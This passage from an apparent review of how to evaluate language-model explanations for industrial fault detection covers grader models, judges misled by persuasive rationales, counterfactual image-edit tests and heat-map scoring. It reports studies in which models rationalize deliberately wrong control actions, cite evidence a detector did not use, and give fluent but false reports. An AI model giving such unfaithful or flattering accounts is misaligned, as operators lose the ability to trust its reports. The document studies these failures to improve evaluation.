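| AnomalyJev | The labels | 0.940 | 0.890 |

The graders that were given the true defect did far better than the judge that wasn't, although that judge was also a different model with a shorter prompt. In a cleaner comparison that used Qwen3-VL-30B throughout, adding the ground truth in words raised the model's ρ for correctness from 0.864 to 0.946. It still reached 0.941 with the words but no image, so once someone has written down the true fault, grading mostly means comparing two texts.

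Anyone who doesn't want to train a grader can use the method in the second-to-last row, where a general-purpose model extracted the claims and the same fixed rule scored them. Its scores agreed with the experts as closely as AnomalyJev's did. A judge that gives scores directly needs detailed criteria. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated overall quality instead of applying such criteria, their ρ for correctness fell to about 0.91.

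These figures understate the differences between the graders. Half of the 440 explanations concerned faultless products, for which the verdict alone decides the rating, and every grader checked on that half did almost perfectly. A score based only on the verdict would reach 0.871 overall. On physical flaws such as cuts and scratches, AnomalyJev's ρ for correctness was 0.715, compared with about 0.84 for the two strongest judges. On VisA, which AnomalyJev had not trained on, its ρ was 0.871, compared with 0.93 for those judges. Explanations on VisA often gave positions relative to parts of the product, and the grid can't represent such positions.

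Both experts also co-wrote the paper. They agreed closely with each other (ρ = 0.984 for correctness), but the fixed rule follows much the same scheme as their rating instructions, so inspectors with other priorities might agree with the rule less.

AnomalyJev's main advantages are speed and price. It takes 0.11 seconds per explanation and costs $0.06 per thousand, while Gemini 3.1 Pro takes 4.56 seconds and costs $8.85 per thousand. The difference would matter to a developer who scores every training checkpoint, but a plant operator who grades a few thousand explanations a month could choose Gemini, the stronger judge, with little extra time or expense.

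Wang and colleagues also used AnomalyJev to score 11,586 explanations and compare five models specialized for inspection with six general-purpose ones. The specialized models averaged 0.503 for correctness and 0.543 for completeness, compared with 0.439 and 0.514 for the general-purpose models. Neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.37 and 0.42). With so few models, the comparison could have missed a real but moderate advantage, but a buyer can't assume that a specialized model explains better.

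AnomalyGPT ranked first for correctness. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to its templated sentences, which rarely include a checkable detail that is wrong. But it often states the number of defects, and the formulas don't score that number even when it is wrong. On the 40 images they rated, the experts ranked AnomalyGPT fifth for correctness, while AnomalyJev ranked it second.

### What a judge needs in its prompt

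Paying for a stronger judge doesn't make up for missing evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges assess whether statements followed from a source document. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Without the document, their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, slightly above the 0.5 expected from chance. With it, their balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795. The study tested whether the document supported the statements, but the same logic applies to testing whether an explanation is correct. A judge without a record of the fault can notice that a sentence reads oddly, but has little basis for rejecting a sensible sentence about the wrong fault.

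The form of the ground truth also matters. Giving the judge the correct answer helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, where many texts are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82 percent of the precision gained from the article. A fault's type and location usually have one right answer each, so an evaluator can supply the labels. For a cause or a remedy, it is probably better to supply the facts (which part failed, what the technician changed, whether the fault returned) than a reference explanation, because the judge may treat its wording as the only acceptable one.

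Some systems use a judge's feedback to rewrite the text, and a judge that hasn't seen the evidence can make the text worse. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model revised answers that had to satisfy a list of instructions. Feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions lowered the share satisfied from 84 to 70 percent. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87 percent.

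### Similar words with the wrong cause

Overlap scores are especially weak when an explanation gives a cause, because a wrong cause can share more words with the reference than a right one. Suppose the reference is "The cable failed its test because a blade cut the insulation." One model outputs "The cable failed its test because a clamp crushed the insulation." Nine of its eleven words appear in the reference, but the cause is wrong. Another model outputs "Knife damage exposed the wire", which is right but shares only the word "the" with the reference.

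*CloudIR-Bench* documents this problem in real incident reports. In one incident, customers of Google's cloud services could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model correctly identified file uploads as the affected function but gave the cause as "the backend service, API, or database". Its prediction still scored highly. Reports often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The summary in the model's prompt usually mentions A, so a prediction that repeats A can share many words with the reference even if it gets B wrong.

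The researchers checked 375 predicted causes by hand, 125 from each of three models. Only 99 (26.4 percent) were correct. Seven of those matched the reference precisely, and most of the other 92 left out details. Of the 276 wrong predictions, the annotators attributed 84 to factual errors and 73 to faulty reasoning. In 16 cases the model declined to name a cause, and the remaining 103 fitted none of these categories. On the full dataset, the same three models had average BERTScores between about 79 and 82 out of 100, which a reader could easily mistake for a high success rate.

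The scores were no better at comparing models. In a second hand-checked sample, this one of proposed repairs, GPT-4.1 was correct in 49 of 125 cases and Qwen3-32B in 28. On the full dataset, the two models' average BERTScores for repairs differed by at most 0.9 points on each of the five cloud systems, and Qwen3-32B scored higher on three. The hand-checked sample is much smaller than the full dataset, but a score that measures correctness should reflect a gap of 39 to 22 percent.

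A similarity score can even rise when a system stops detecting faults. *O-VAD* (Yuan, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks objects in industrial videos and writes a report on any anomaly. The full system flagged every video in the liquid category, two thirds of which contained a fault. When the researchers removed the tracking to see what it contributed, the system flagged none of them, but its similarity score rose from 0.666 to 0.867.

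The rise comes from how Yuan and colleagues calculated the score. The score measures how similar the system's name for the fault is to the true name, using "normal" as the system's answer if it reports no fault. The third of the videos without faults therefore matched perfectly. For the overall average to reach 0.867, "normal" must have scored about 0.80 on average against the names of real faults, since (0.867 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.80. Because a system that misses a fault such as a leak can still score about 0.80, the score can't establish whether a system found the fault.

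### Fluent reports and generous judges

A model judge can avoid the problem of shared words but still give a high score to a false report that reads well. Yuan and colleagues asked five graduate researchers with experience in industrial vision or robotics to rate reports on ten videos, using a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o then rated reports on the same videos, using almost the same questions. The table compares O-VAD with Qwen3-VL-32B, which worked from the video frames without tracking.

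| Question | Qwen3, rated by people | Qwen3, rated by GPT-4o | O-VAD, rated by people | O-VAD, rated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the verdict right? | 2.70 | 2.60 | 4.98 | 4.60 |
| Is the type of fault right? | 2.60 | 1.80 | 4.26 | 1.80 |
| Does the text reflect the video, with nothing invented? | 3.28 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 3.90 |
| Does it cover all the important changes? | 3.36 | 4.00 | 4.58 | 3.90 |
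| Is the causal reasoning sound? | 3.02 | 3.70 | 4.30 | 3.60 |
| Could an operator act on it? | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.16 | 3.40 |
| How good is it overall? | 3.00 | 2.70 | 4.28 | 3.50 |

People rated O-VAD higher on every question. GPT-4o also rated O-VAD higher on the verdict, usefulness and overall quality, but it rated Qwen3 higher on all three questions about the explanation itself. It gave Qwen3 only 2.60 for its verdicts but 4.90 for reflecting the video. Someone who chose a system by that last score alone would choose the one that was wrong more often.

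Yuan and colleagues attribute the reversal to model judges' known tendency to favour fluent prose, whereas the human experts marked down well-written accounts that reached the wrong conclusion. GPT-4o may also have read the question literally, since a report that misses a leak can be accurate in everything it mentions. A literal reading can't fully explain the reversal, because Qwen3 also reported faults in faultless videos. People gave its verdicts on those videos an average score of 1.13.

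GPT-4o wasn't always generous. It gave O-VAD 1.80 for the type of fault, while people gave 4.26. Most likely, people accepted a loosely matching name and GPT-4o didn't. A written matching rule can settle that kind of disagreement. The study is small, and Yuan and colleagues built the system being rated. They also don't specify how much of each video GPT-4o saw. The study is good evidence that the two kinds of rating can differ, but only weak evidence of how often.

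*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that isolates the effect of the explanation. Fourteen judges were given an image, a question and a proposed answer, but no reference answer. They judged the same answers with and without an explanation. On average, they rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7 percent with an ordinary justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as ordinary justifications. Generic text that didn't support the specific answer didn't make the judges more likely to accept it.

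The judges also stopped rejecting some right answers, and this rejection rate fell from 23.3 to 12.6 percent. To separate poorer judgement from greater leniency, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. With *R*_w for the share of wrong answers rejected, *R*_r for the share of right answers rejected, and *z* for the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve,

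$$d'=z(R_w)-z(R_r),\qquad c=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w)+z(R_r)\right]$$

A higher *d*′ means that the judge separates right from wrong answers better, and a lower *c* means that it accepts more of both. For the average rates above, *d*′ barely changes (0.54 to 0.61), but *c* falls from −0.46 to −0.84, so the explanations mostly made the judges more lenient. This is hard to see from overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points. An evaluator should therefore report how many wrong explanations a judge catches as well as its accuracy.

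However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. Explanations did sway Luna on a separate set of images.

Models vary in the same way on medical scans. In *Med-StepBench*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked models whether statements about cancer scans matched the images. Some statements were false, and some came with a plausible rationale written by a language model or a clinician. The table gives the share of false statements that each model caught.

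| Model | No rationale | Rationale by a language model | Rationale by a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Flamingo | 84% | 24% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 96% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| MedM-VL 3D | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| MedM-VL 2D | 60% | 57% | 58% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that rationales steer models away from the visual evidence. That holds for the clinicians' rationales in four of the five models. But when a language model had written the rationale, both Gemini models caught more false statements, while Med-Flamingo missed most of them. MedM-VL 2D hardly changed with either kind of rationale. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that clinicians' writing is more persuasive because it resembles the models' training text, which is plausible but untested.

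The high figures in the first column also overstate how well the models could tell false statements from true ones. Precision, the share of flagged statements that were false, never exceeded 53 percent. If about half the statements were false, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96 percent by objecting to nearly everything, true or false. The clinicians' rationales may therefore have made the models less inclined to object, as in Cai and colleagues' experiment, without much reducing their ability to read the scans, which was already poor.

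The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three judges on explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings were little better than chance at identifying the explanations whose advice would work, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.56 to 0.62. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, one judge reached an area of 0.96.

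For a fault, the equivalent would be to ask "Would replacing this part stop the fault?" instead of "Is this explanation correct?" The researchers could calculate the true outcome of each request and so find out which judge was good enough to trust, but plant operators have to get true outcomes from injected faults or confirmed repairs.

Agreement between several judges cannot replace ground truth, because judges that share a bias will agree with each other. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three judges and 12 people assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The judges were a reasonable stand-in for people on whether an explanation gave the cause and a usable action, and they were nearly unanimous on those criteria, more so than the people were. But all three passed explanations more readily than people did, especially for brevity, where they passed about 90 percent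 and people passed 58 percent.

### Testing the grader before using it

Before relying on any grader, a plant can have two people independently score a sample of its own explanations against known faults. The sample should consist mainly of defective items, because faultless ones make every grader look good. The evaluator should then compare the grader's average score with the two people's, as well as the rank order, because a grader that gave every explanation exactly one point too many would still have a Spearman's ρ of 1.

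Testing with deliberately edited explanations reveals problems that a general sample may miss. Wang and colleagues rewrote 150 explanations in four ways and checked whether AnomalyJev extracted the right claims. It did so in every case when the defect type was changed, in 94 percent when the location was changed and in 93 percent when the text was paraphrased. When the explanation was just "Yes, there is a defect", it correctly found no type or location 83 percent of the time. An earlier version, trained without such rewrites, failed on every one of these bare answers because every text in its training data named a type. It would have credited or penalized models that gave vague answers for claims that weren't in those answers.

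The most useful edit for testing how a grader scores causes keeps the symptom and changes only what follows "because". If the grader gives "The cable failed its test because a clamp crushed the insulation" nearly the same score as the version with the blade, its scores for causes can't be trusted, even if it scores fault type and location well.

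## Testing whether an explanation reflects what the detection rested on

An explanation can match the known fault and have nothing to do with why the alarm went off. Suppose a detector flags a cable because of a spot of glare near the connector. A language model is given the same photograph and correctly describes a cut at the lower left, so checking its explanation against the known fault finds no errors. The next cable has the same kind of cut but no glare, and the detector passes it. A third cable has glare but no cut. The detector raises an alarm, and the model may describe a defect that isn't there. The engineer could not have predicted either failure from the first explanation, even though it was correct about the cut.

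Comparing an explanation with ground truth can't reveal what the detection rested on, because ground truth describes the cable, not the detector. A wrong explanation of a correct detection is easier to spot than a true one that cites evidence the detector didn't use. *AD-FM* (2025) uses the term "spurious correctness" for cases such as an inspection model that detects an anomaly but refers to an irrelevant region. A labelled image shows that the region is wrong, but not what the verdict depended on. Finding that out requires changing the input and running the system again.

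### Changing the input and running the system again

| What the tester does | What it can show | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the region that the explanation cites with the matching patch from a normal part | Whether the verdict depended on that region | The same replacement somewhere else on the part |
| Swaps the photograph for one with a different fault and keeps the rest of the prompt | Whether the text depends on the image | Repeated runs on the original photograph |
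| Changes a sensor reading by a known amount | Whether the text follows the record, and whether it flags the error | The same period with the true readings |
| Scores a heat map against a fixed bright spot at the centre of the image | Whether the map finds defects better than a guess | Another image's map of the same product |

If separate programs produce the verdict and the text, the tester should rerun both, because one can change while the other stays the same.

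*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) automates the first test for everyday photographs, driving scenes and questions about spatial relations. A model answers a question about an image and explains its answer. Another language model lists the visual details cited in the explanation, and an image editor changes one of them. A program then checks that the edit changed enough of the target region and not too much of the rest, and the first model answers again. In one example, a model cited the strings of a racket. The editor replaced them with a solid surface, but the model repeated its answer and still mentioned strings.

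A model passes only if both its new answer and its new explanation fit the edited image. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 0.60 out of 1, and the other five models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. After a single edit, Gemini's answers fitted the new image 71 percent of the time and its explanations 61 percent, so it sometimes gave an acceptable answer while citing evidence that was no longer there. The automatic grading seems reliable, since two people agreed on 88 of 100 cases and the grader matched them on 83 of those.

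A model can pass the test without changing its verdict. A car without headlights is still recognizably a car, so the model may still call it one, but its explanation has to stop citing the headlights. Ding and colleagues also warn that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency. A failure is ambiguous too, because the model may have ignored the edited image or misread it. All six models scored lowest on the spatial questions, so misreading probably accounts for part of the gap.

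*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures how far an edit moves the answer, even when the top answer stays the same. The researchers removed one object from each image in about 5,300 test cases and compared the probabilities that eight models gave to each possible answer before (*p*) and after (*q*):

$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

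If the probability of "defective" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of "normal" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the shift is 0.3. The researchers then correlated the shift with whether the explanation mentioned the removed object. If explanations reflected what the answers depended on, they would mention the objects whose removal caused large shifts.

The correlations were positive but weak. On two sets of images, they averaged 0.303 and 0.264 when the model answered first and explained afterwards, and 0.200 and 0.129 when it reasoned first. Even a correlation of 0.303 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation. It is surprising that answering first gave the higher correlations, since models can fit evidence to an answer they have already given. Reasoning first may have given lower ones because step-by-step reasoning also describes objects that turn out not to matter.

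The same answer-first explanations scored about 0.95 on a simpler version of the test, which counts a failure only if removing the object changes the top answer and the explanation doesn't mention the object. For Qwen3.5-9B, removal changed 9.4 percent of answers in a sample of 500, so explanations that never mentioned the removed object would still have scored about 0.91.

As a control, which any plant can copy, the researchers also told the image editor to reproduce each picture without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first, it changed 3.6 percent of its answers in this control and 9.4 percent after a real removal. When it reasoned first, it changed 8.0 percent in the control and 13.8 percent after a real removal. More than half of the changes when it reasoned first may therefore have come from traces of the editing or from unstable answers.

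Swapping the whole photograph is a cruder test, but it requires no editing. One version uses blank images, which several models described in detail. A photograph of a different fault is usually better because it resembles a normal input, and the tester can choose one with a different correct answer. *ModaLens* (2026) swaps images this way for medical models and counts how often the answer changes, with swapped questions as a comparison. In a plant, the tester could leave the detector's label "cut" in the prompt and attach a photograph of a burnt cable. If the model still describes a cut, it is following the label.

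Some models write that they are checking the image again, and swapping the image can also test this claim. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) lets a model reason about one image, substitutes another, and adds a sentence about taking a second look. The model processes its whole input again with the new image, so it has access to the new details. If it keeps describing the old image, the sentence about a second look is not evidence that the model used the image again.

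### How to read a heat map's score

A heat map makes a claim about location, and researchers often score it with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the measure that Khvatskii and colleagues applied to verdicts on welds. For a map, it is the chance that a random defective pixel gets a higher value than a random normal pixel in the same image. With *s*₊ for the first value and *s*₋ for the second,

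$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_+>s_-)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+=s_-)$$

A small map might have two defective cells with values of 0.6 and 0.2 and three normal cells with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which makes six pairs of a defective and a normal cell. The value 0.6 is higher than all three normal values and 0.2 is higher than one, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the map tends to give normal areas higher values than the defect.

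But beating 0.5 is too easy, because products usually sit in the middle of the photograph and defects are on the product. On MVTec AD, a fixed bright spot at the centre of every image scores 0.760 without using the image. A map that scores 0.70 is therefore better than random but worse than the fixed spot.

### A detector whose attention misses the defect

Lee used these measures in a preregistered study of Clef-flash, a model that Cloudflare released in 2026. The model answers a question such as "Does this part have a defect?" with probabilities for "true" and "false", without writing any text. A large backbone, adapted from Qwen3.5-9B, processes the image and the question. A small "decision head" then computes the probabilities from the backbone's output. The head assigns attention weights to every part of the image, so a developer might display them to an operator as a map of where the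 model looked.

| Measurement on MVTec AD | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Detection: separating defective images from good ones | 0.924 |
| Head's attention, as a map of the defect | 0.391 |
| Head's attention for a different image of the same product | 0.561 |
| Fixed spot at the centre | 0.760 |
| Backbone's attention, when asked about defects | 0.863 |
| Backbone's attention, when asked whether the image shows the product | 0.708 |
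| Backbone's attention, when asked whether the image is in colour | 0.613 |
| The colour question again, without the inspection context | 0.314 |

The model detected defects well, but its head's attention located them worse than chance, and worse than a map taken from another image. Inverting the map would not be a safe fix, because the average score was clearly below 0.5 for only eight of the 15 products, and a larger version of the model scored 0.549.

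To test whether the verdict depended on this attention, Lee hid all 256 image tokens from the head. Detection stayed the same, and no image's verdict changed. The backbone had already mixed information from the image into the vectors for the question and the options, so the head could produce a verdict without attending to the image directly. A map of the head's attention would therefore mislead an operator about the basis of the verdict, even if it highlighted the defect.

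The backbone's attention looks much more convincing, at 0.863. In a follow-up planned after the first results, Lee kept the images and changed the question. Asking whether the picture showed the product lowered the map's score below the centre control, and also removing the inspection context lowered it below chance. The map's quality therefore depends on the prompt, and a developer who uses a different one may get a useless map. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since a scratch has no bearing on whether a photograph is in colour.

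A map may agree with the labelled defect without showing what the verdict depended on. To test this, Lee divided each image into an eight-by-eight grid and replaced blocks with the matching blocks from the most similar normal image. Replacing every block that contained the defect reversed the verdict for 76.2 percent of the detected images, compared with 3.4 percent when the same number of random normal blocks were replaced. Pasting the defect into a normal image also raised the model's defect score more than pasting in normal blocks from another image did.

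This is good evidence that the verdicts depended on the defect region in these images, but it may not hold for every product. When Lee replaced one block at a time, defect blocks clearly mattered more than other blocks in six of the 15 products. The result was reversed for two products, including cable. The model may also have responded to unfamiliar patterns in general. The results also depended on what filled the replaced blocks. On a subset of images, a map built from the effects of replacing single blocks had an AUROC of 0.632 with real normal patches, but only 0.524 with blurred blocks and 0.514 with inpainted blocks.

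Neither the head's attention nor the backbone's predicted which blocks would affect the verdict (rank correlations of −0.016 and 0.030). Most single blocks had small effects, so noise could be hiding part of a real relationship, but these results are no reason to treat the backbone's attention map as an explanation of the decision.

Lee then retrained the head to direct its attention to artificial defects. The map's score rose from 0.391 to 0.896, but the map's correlation with the effects of replacing blocks was still only 0.002. A supplier can therefore train a model to highlight the right place without making the highlight any more faithful. PatchCore scored 0.979 with 16 normal images, so an operator who only needs the location can use that instead. Engineers need replacement tests to find out what the verdict depended on. The full grid of tests took about 40 seconds per image on Lee's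 computer, compared with 0.6 seconds for a verdict, so it suits an occasional audit better than a production line.

### Corrupting the record

Many monitoring systems use sensor readings instead of photographs, so the tester can change a reading. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, did this with a program that estimates Germany's electricity demand and adjusts generation. At every step, a language model writes one sentence explaining what the program did. The program stores its demand estimate as an explicit number, so the researchers could see exactly how much a false reading changed the estimate.

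In one test, adding 600 megawatts to ten consecutive hourly readings of electricity demand pushed the program's estimate off by as much as 490 megawatts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini each explained all ten steps, and none of the 30 explanations flagged a problem. At one step, the true demand was 52,180 megawatts and the false reading was 52,780. GPT-4o cited the false figure and described the program's action as routine.

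These explanations were faithful in that they matched the record of the numbers the program had acted on, but they were wrong about the demand for electricity. An explainer given only the corrupted reading and the program's own estimates has little basis for correcting them.

It is less clear whether the models should have noticed something odd. The 490-megawatt error was not much larger than the program's usual error of about 403 megawatts. Raval and colleagues did not try larger errors or check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught this one. Their prompt also told the models to focus on practical implications, "not the math".

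The models in the study rationalized wrong actions 80 to 95 percent of the time. For each model, the researchers selected 20 steps at which the program had moved generation in the direction opposite to the next change in demand, although its own planner had a better option. They presented each action as deliberate and asked why the program had chosen it. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions, and Gemini justified 19.

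The figure is therefore the share of selected wrong actions that a model justified when the prompt assumed there was a good reason. It is not the share of all explanations that were false, and the readings and forecasts that the models cited were correct. The figure also doesn't measure faithfulness, because an explanation can accurately report a program's reasons for a bad action. Raval and colleagues acknowledge that they have no record of how they selected the cases, which came from about eight days of data. They also did not try a neutral question, such as whether the action was consistent with the readings. A plant could ask that question about both right and wrong actions and count how often the model objects to each.

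### Following the data or a familiar story

An explanation can also sound right because the model has read about similar failures. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Lunar Lander, a well-known simulation in which a control program must land a spacecraft without tipping it over. GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 explained 44 failed landings from the recorded positions, speeds and engine firings. The researchers then removed the simulation's name from the prompt, reversed how it presented the craft's state, and asked again.

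With the name hidden, correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 but rose for DeepSeek-R1. The first two models' explanations also became more concise and scored as high or higher for helpfulness, so readers might not have noticed the decline. GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 may have partly relied on memorized information about the simulation, but the decline could also have occurred because the reversed data was harder to interpret. The differences were modest, and GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own.

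A more direct test would keep the familiar name and change the data. For example, an engineer could take the record of a pump that failed from overheating and edit it so that the temperature stays flat. If the model still blames overheating, its explanation came from expectation rather than the record.

### Explanations built from the detector's own numbers

One way to avoid a mismatch between the explanation and the detection is to build the explanation from the quantities that triggered the alarm. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) does this for the Tennessee Eastman Process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The simulation has 41 measured variables, 12 variables that the control system can adjust, and 15 faults with known causes.

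The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the readings vary together during normal operation. It raises an alarm when a statistic called *T*² stays above a threshold for six readings in a row. Let *x*ⱼ be the distance of variable *j* from its normal average, in standard deviations. The position of the reading along direction *i* is *t*ᵢ, the normal variance in that direction is λᵢ, and the weight of variable *j* in it is *p*ⱼᵢ. Then

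$$T^2=\sum_i \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i},\qquad c_j=x_j\sum_i \frac{t_i}{\lambda_i}\,p_{ji},\qquad \sum_j c_j=T^2$$

The variables' contributions *c*ⱼ add up exactly to the alarm score. FaultExplainer gives the language model the six variables with the largest contributions, their changes from normal, and a description of the plant. The list of variables accurately shows what raised the score, though it leaves out the smaller contributions. The model then has to infer a cause from it.

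The detector caught 11 of the 15 faults. For each one, Khan and colleagues gave the models all 15 possible causes and asked for the three most likely. GPT-4o's list included the true cause, or one that the variables couldn't distinguish from it, for seven of the 11 faults, and o1-preview's did for nine. Counting only the first cause on each list, the totals fall to four and five. GPT-4o also listed the loss of feed A for all 11 faults, so listing it for the fault where feed A really was lost is weak evidence that the model diagnosed that fault.

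Fault 10 shows how a faithful list can lead to the wrong cause. The temperature of feed C was varying, but the six variables on the list were mostly flows and valve positions elsewhere, such as the flow of feed A, which had risen by 44 percent. o1-preview attributed the fault to a slow decline in the chemical reaction and explained how this would produce all six changes. The explanation was coherent, but nothing on the list was directly linked to feed C's temperature. A control system compensates for a fault by adjusting other parts of the plant, so the largest changes can be far from the cause.

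Accounting for all six variables doesn't show that a cause is right, either. Without the list of causes, o1-preview correctly identified an excess of an inert gas as the cause of a different fault, and its answer included a claim to explain all six changes. GPT-4o's answer included the same claim for a vague cause, "increased reactor pressure or flow rate".

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory that leaves less for the language model to infer. Its diagnostic program, PRO-AID, contains equations that the readings of a healthy plant must satisfy, such as the balance of heat entering and leaving a heat exchanger. The difference between the two sides of an equation is its residual. Each known fault should make a particular set of residuals nonzero, so PRO-AID can match the observed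 set to a fault. GPT-4 then puts the result into words.

In a test on a liquid-sodium loop, operators added 10 °C to the output of one temperature sensor. About a minute later, five residuals became active, and the system correctly named the faulty sensor. All five equations also used readings from a flow meter, so the active residuals alone could not identify the temperature sensor as the faulty one. The diagnosis also depended on the residuals that stayed at zero, and GPT-4 could explain that other faults would have produced a different pattern.

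This test used only one injected fault, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate. An explanation can accurately report PRO-AID's reasoning and still be wrong if the equations don't fit the plant or the true fault isn't on the list of possible faults. Suppose loose insulation made the sensor read low. If the list included a faulty sensor but not loose insulation, the explanation could name the sensor and cite the right residuals, and a technician could replace a working sensor as a result.

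Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, take a similar approach to product images. Their detector looks for structural faults, such as scratches, and logical faults, such as a missing part. Two of its five scores compare small patches with normal images, two compare the overall mix of visual features, and one counts parts. The detector divides each score by a value that 99 percent of normal images stay below, so anything above 1 is unusual. It then combines the adjusted scores *s*:

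$$S=\left(\sum_b s_b^{\,6}\right)^{1/6}$$

To explain an alarm, the system adds up how far the scores in each group exceed 1. If the two patch scores have the larger total, it calls the fault structural. Otherwise it calls the fault logical and can report the most unusual count, such as no labels where there should be two.

The system named the correct type for 73.8 percent of the faults on average, but for 52.9 percent in images of pushpins. Li and colleagues present the average as evidence that the explanations are largely faithful to the detector's decisions. But they compared the stated type with the labelled type, so the figure measures correctness rather than faithfulness. For example, if a scratch mainly raises the scores for logical faults, an explanation that calls it a logical fault is faithful to the detector's decision but names the wrong type.

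The explanation may not be faithful either, because the system weights the scores differently when it explains a fault than when it detects one. Suppose the three logical scores are 1.5 each and the two structural scores are 2.2 and 1.0. The logical scores exceed 1 by a total of 1.5 and the structural scores by 1.2, so the system calls the fault logical. But the detector raises each score to the sixth power, which gives the score of 2.2 much more influence, and the combined score is 2.30. Without the structural scores it would fall to 1.80, and without the logical ones only to 2.20. The alarm therefore depended mainly on structural evidence. Recalculating the combined score without each group in turn would give a more faithful explanation and take almost no extra computation.

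The counts can also be wrong. Li and colleagues show two normal bags of screws with identical parts, but the counting model reported different numbers of nuts for them. If a low count for such a bag triggered an alarm, the explanation "a nut is missing" would accurately describe why the alarm was raised, even though no nut was missing. An engineer can estimate how often this happens by running the counter on bags known to be complete.

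## Adding retrieved evidence and measuring what it changes

An explanation built from a detector's numbers can use only what the detector measured. In the simulated chemical plant, the list of variables accurately showed what had raised the alarm, but the language model still had to infer the cause by itself. Retrieval gives the model more evidence, such as a repair manual or the record of a similar past fault. This can greatly improve an explanation when the search finds the right document and the model uses it well. A wrong document can make the explanation worse, and also harder to doubt because it has a source.

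### From a fault to a passage in the prompt

Developers first decide what to put in the index, the collection that the program searches. Manuals are the obvious choice. For example, the turbine blade system that Malikussaid and Gohar built searches repair procedures. Developers can also index past cases. In *Ontology-Grounded Large Language Models for Reliable Querying of Wind Turbine Inspection Knowledge*, Verstraeten, Chesterman and colleagues turned gearbox inspection reports into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that a language model can use to answer questions. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a system at Bosch that compares a new maintenance event with a graph of earlier ones. Experts weight each kind of detail, and partial matches score lower.

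In *From Issues to Insights*, Pöttgen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) indexed developers' reports and discussions about Mattermost, an open-source messaging program. They kept only closed issues to make sure developers had built the features under discussion.

For product inspection, the index can also hold pictures. The system in *Global Logic and Local Search* links normal reference images to written standards. For a cable, GPT-5 proposes parts to check, such as the outer sheath and the copper cores, and a segmentation model finds them in photographs of good cables. GPT-5 also lists likely defects, such as cuts in the insulation, and adds rules for telling similar ones apart, such as using depth to distinguish a scratch from a crack. It infers these defects from a text description, without any record of past defects in this cable at this plant. In the prompt, these guesses can look just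 like the manufacturer's documentation, so it makes sense to label each entry with its author and date.

Next, the program needs a query. Malikussaid and Gohar's system uses the detector's label. Reason-IAD, the system in *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning*, uses the photograph. An encoder converts the photograph into a vector *v* and the name of each product category into a vector *k*. The program then calculates how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

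$$\text{similarity}=\frac{v^{\top}k}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

It adds the descriptions of the two best-matching categories to the prompt. Each description covers the product's normal appearance and its defect patterns. Because the search matches only on the product, a mistaken fault label can't affect the results. But the model still has to identify which of the described defects is in the photograph.

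In Pöttgen and colleagues' system, a language model rewrites the user's question in several ways. The program searches for each version, removes duplicates and passes on the 15 chunks (short pieces of text) that a ranking model scores highest. Splitting documents into chunks can cause problems, since a paragraph from the middle of a manual may reach the language model without the heading that identified the machine.

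### Where retrieval goes wrong

A search ranks passages by similarity, so unless someone sets a minimum score, it returns the closest ones even when the index contains nothing relevant. It will therefore still return documents for a fault that is new to the plant.

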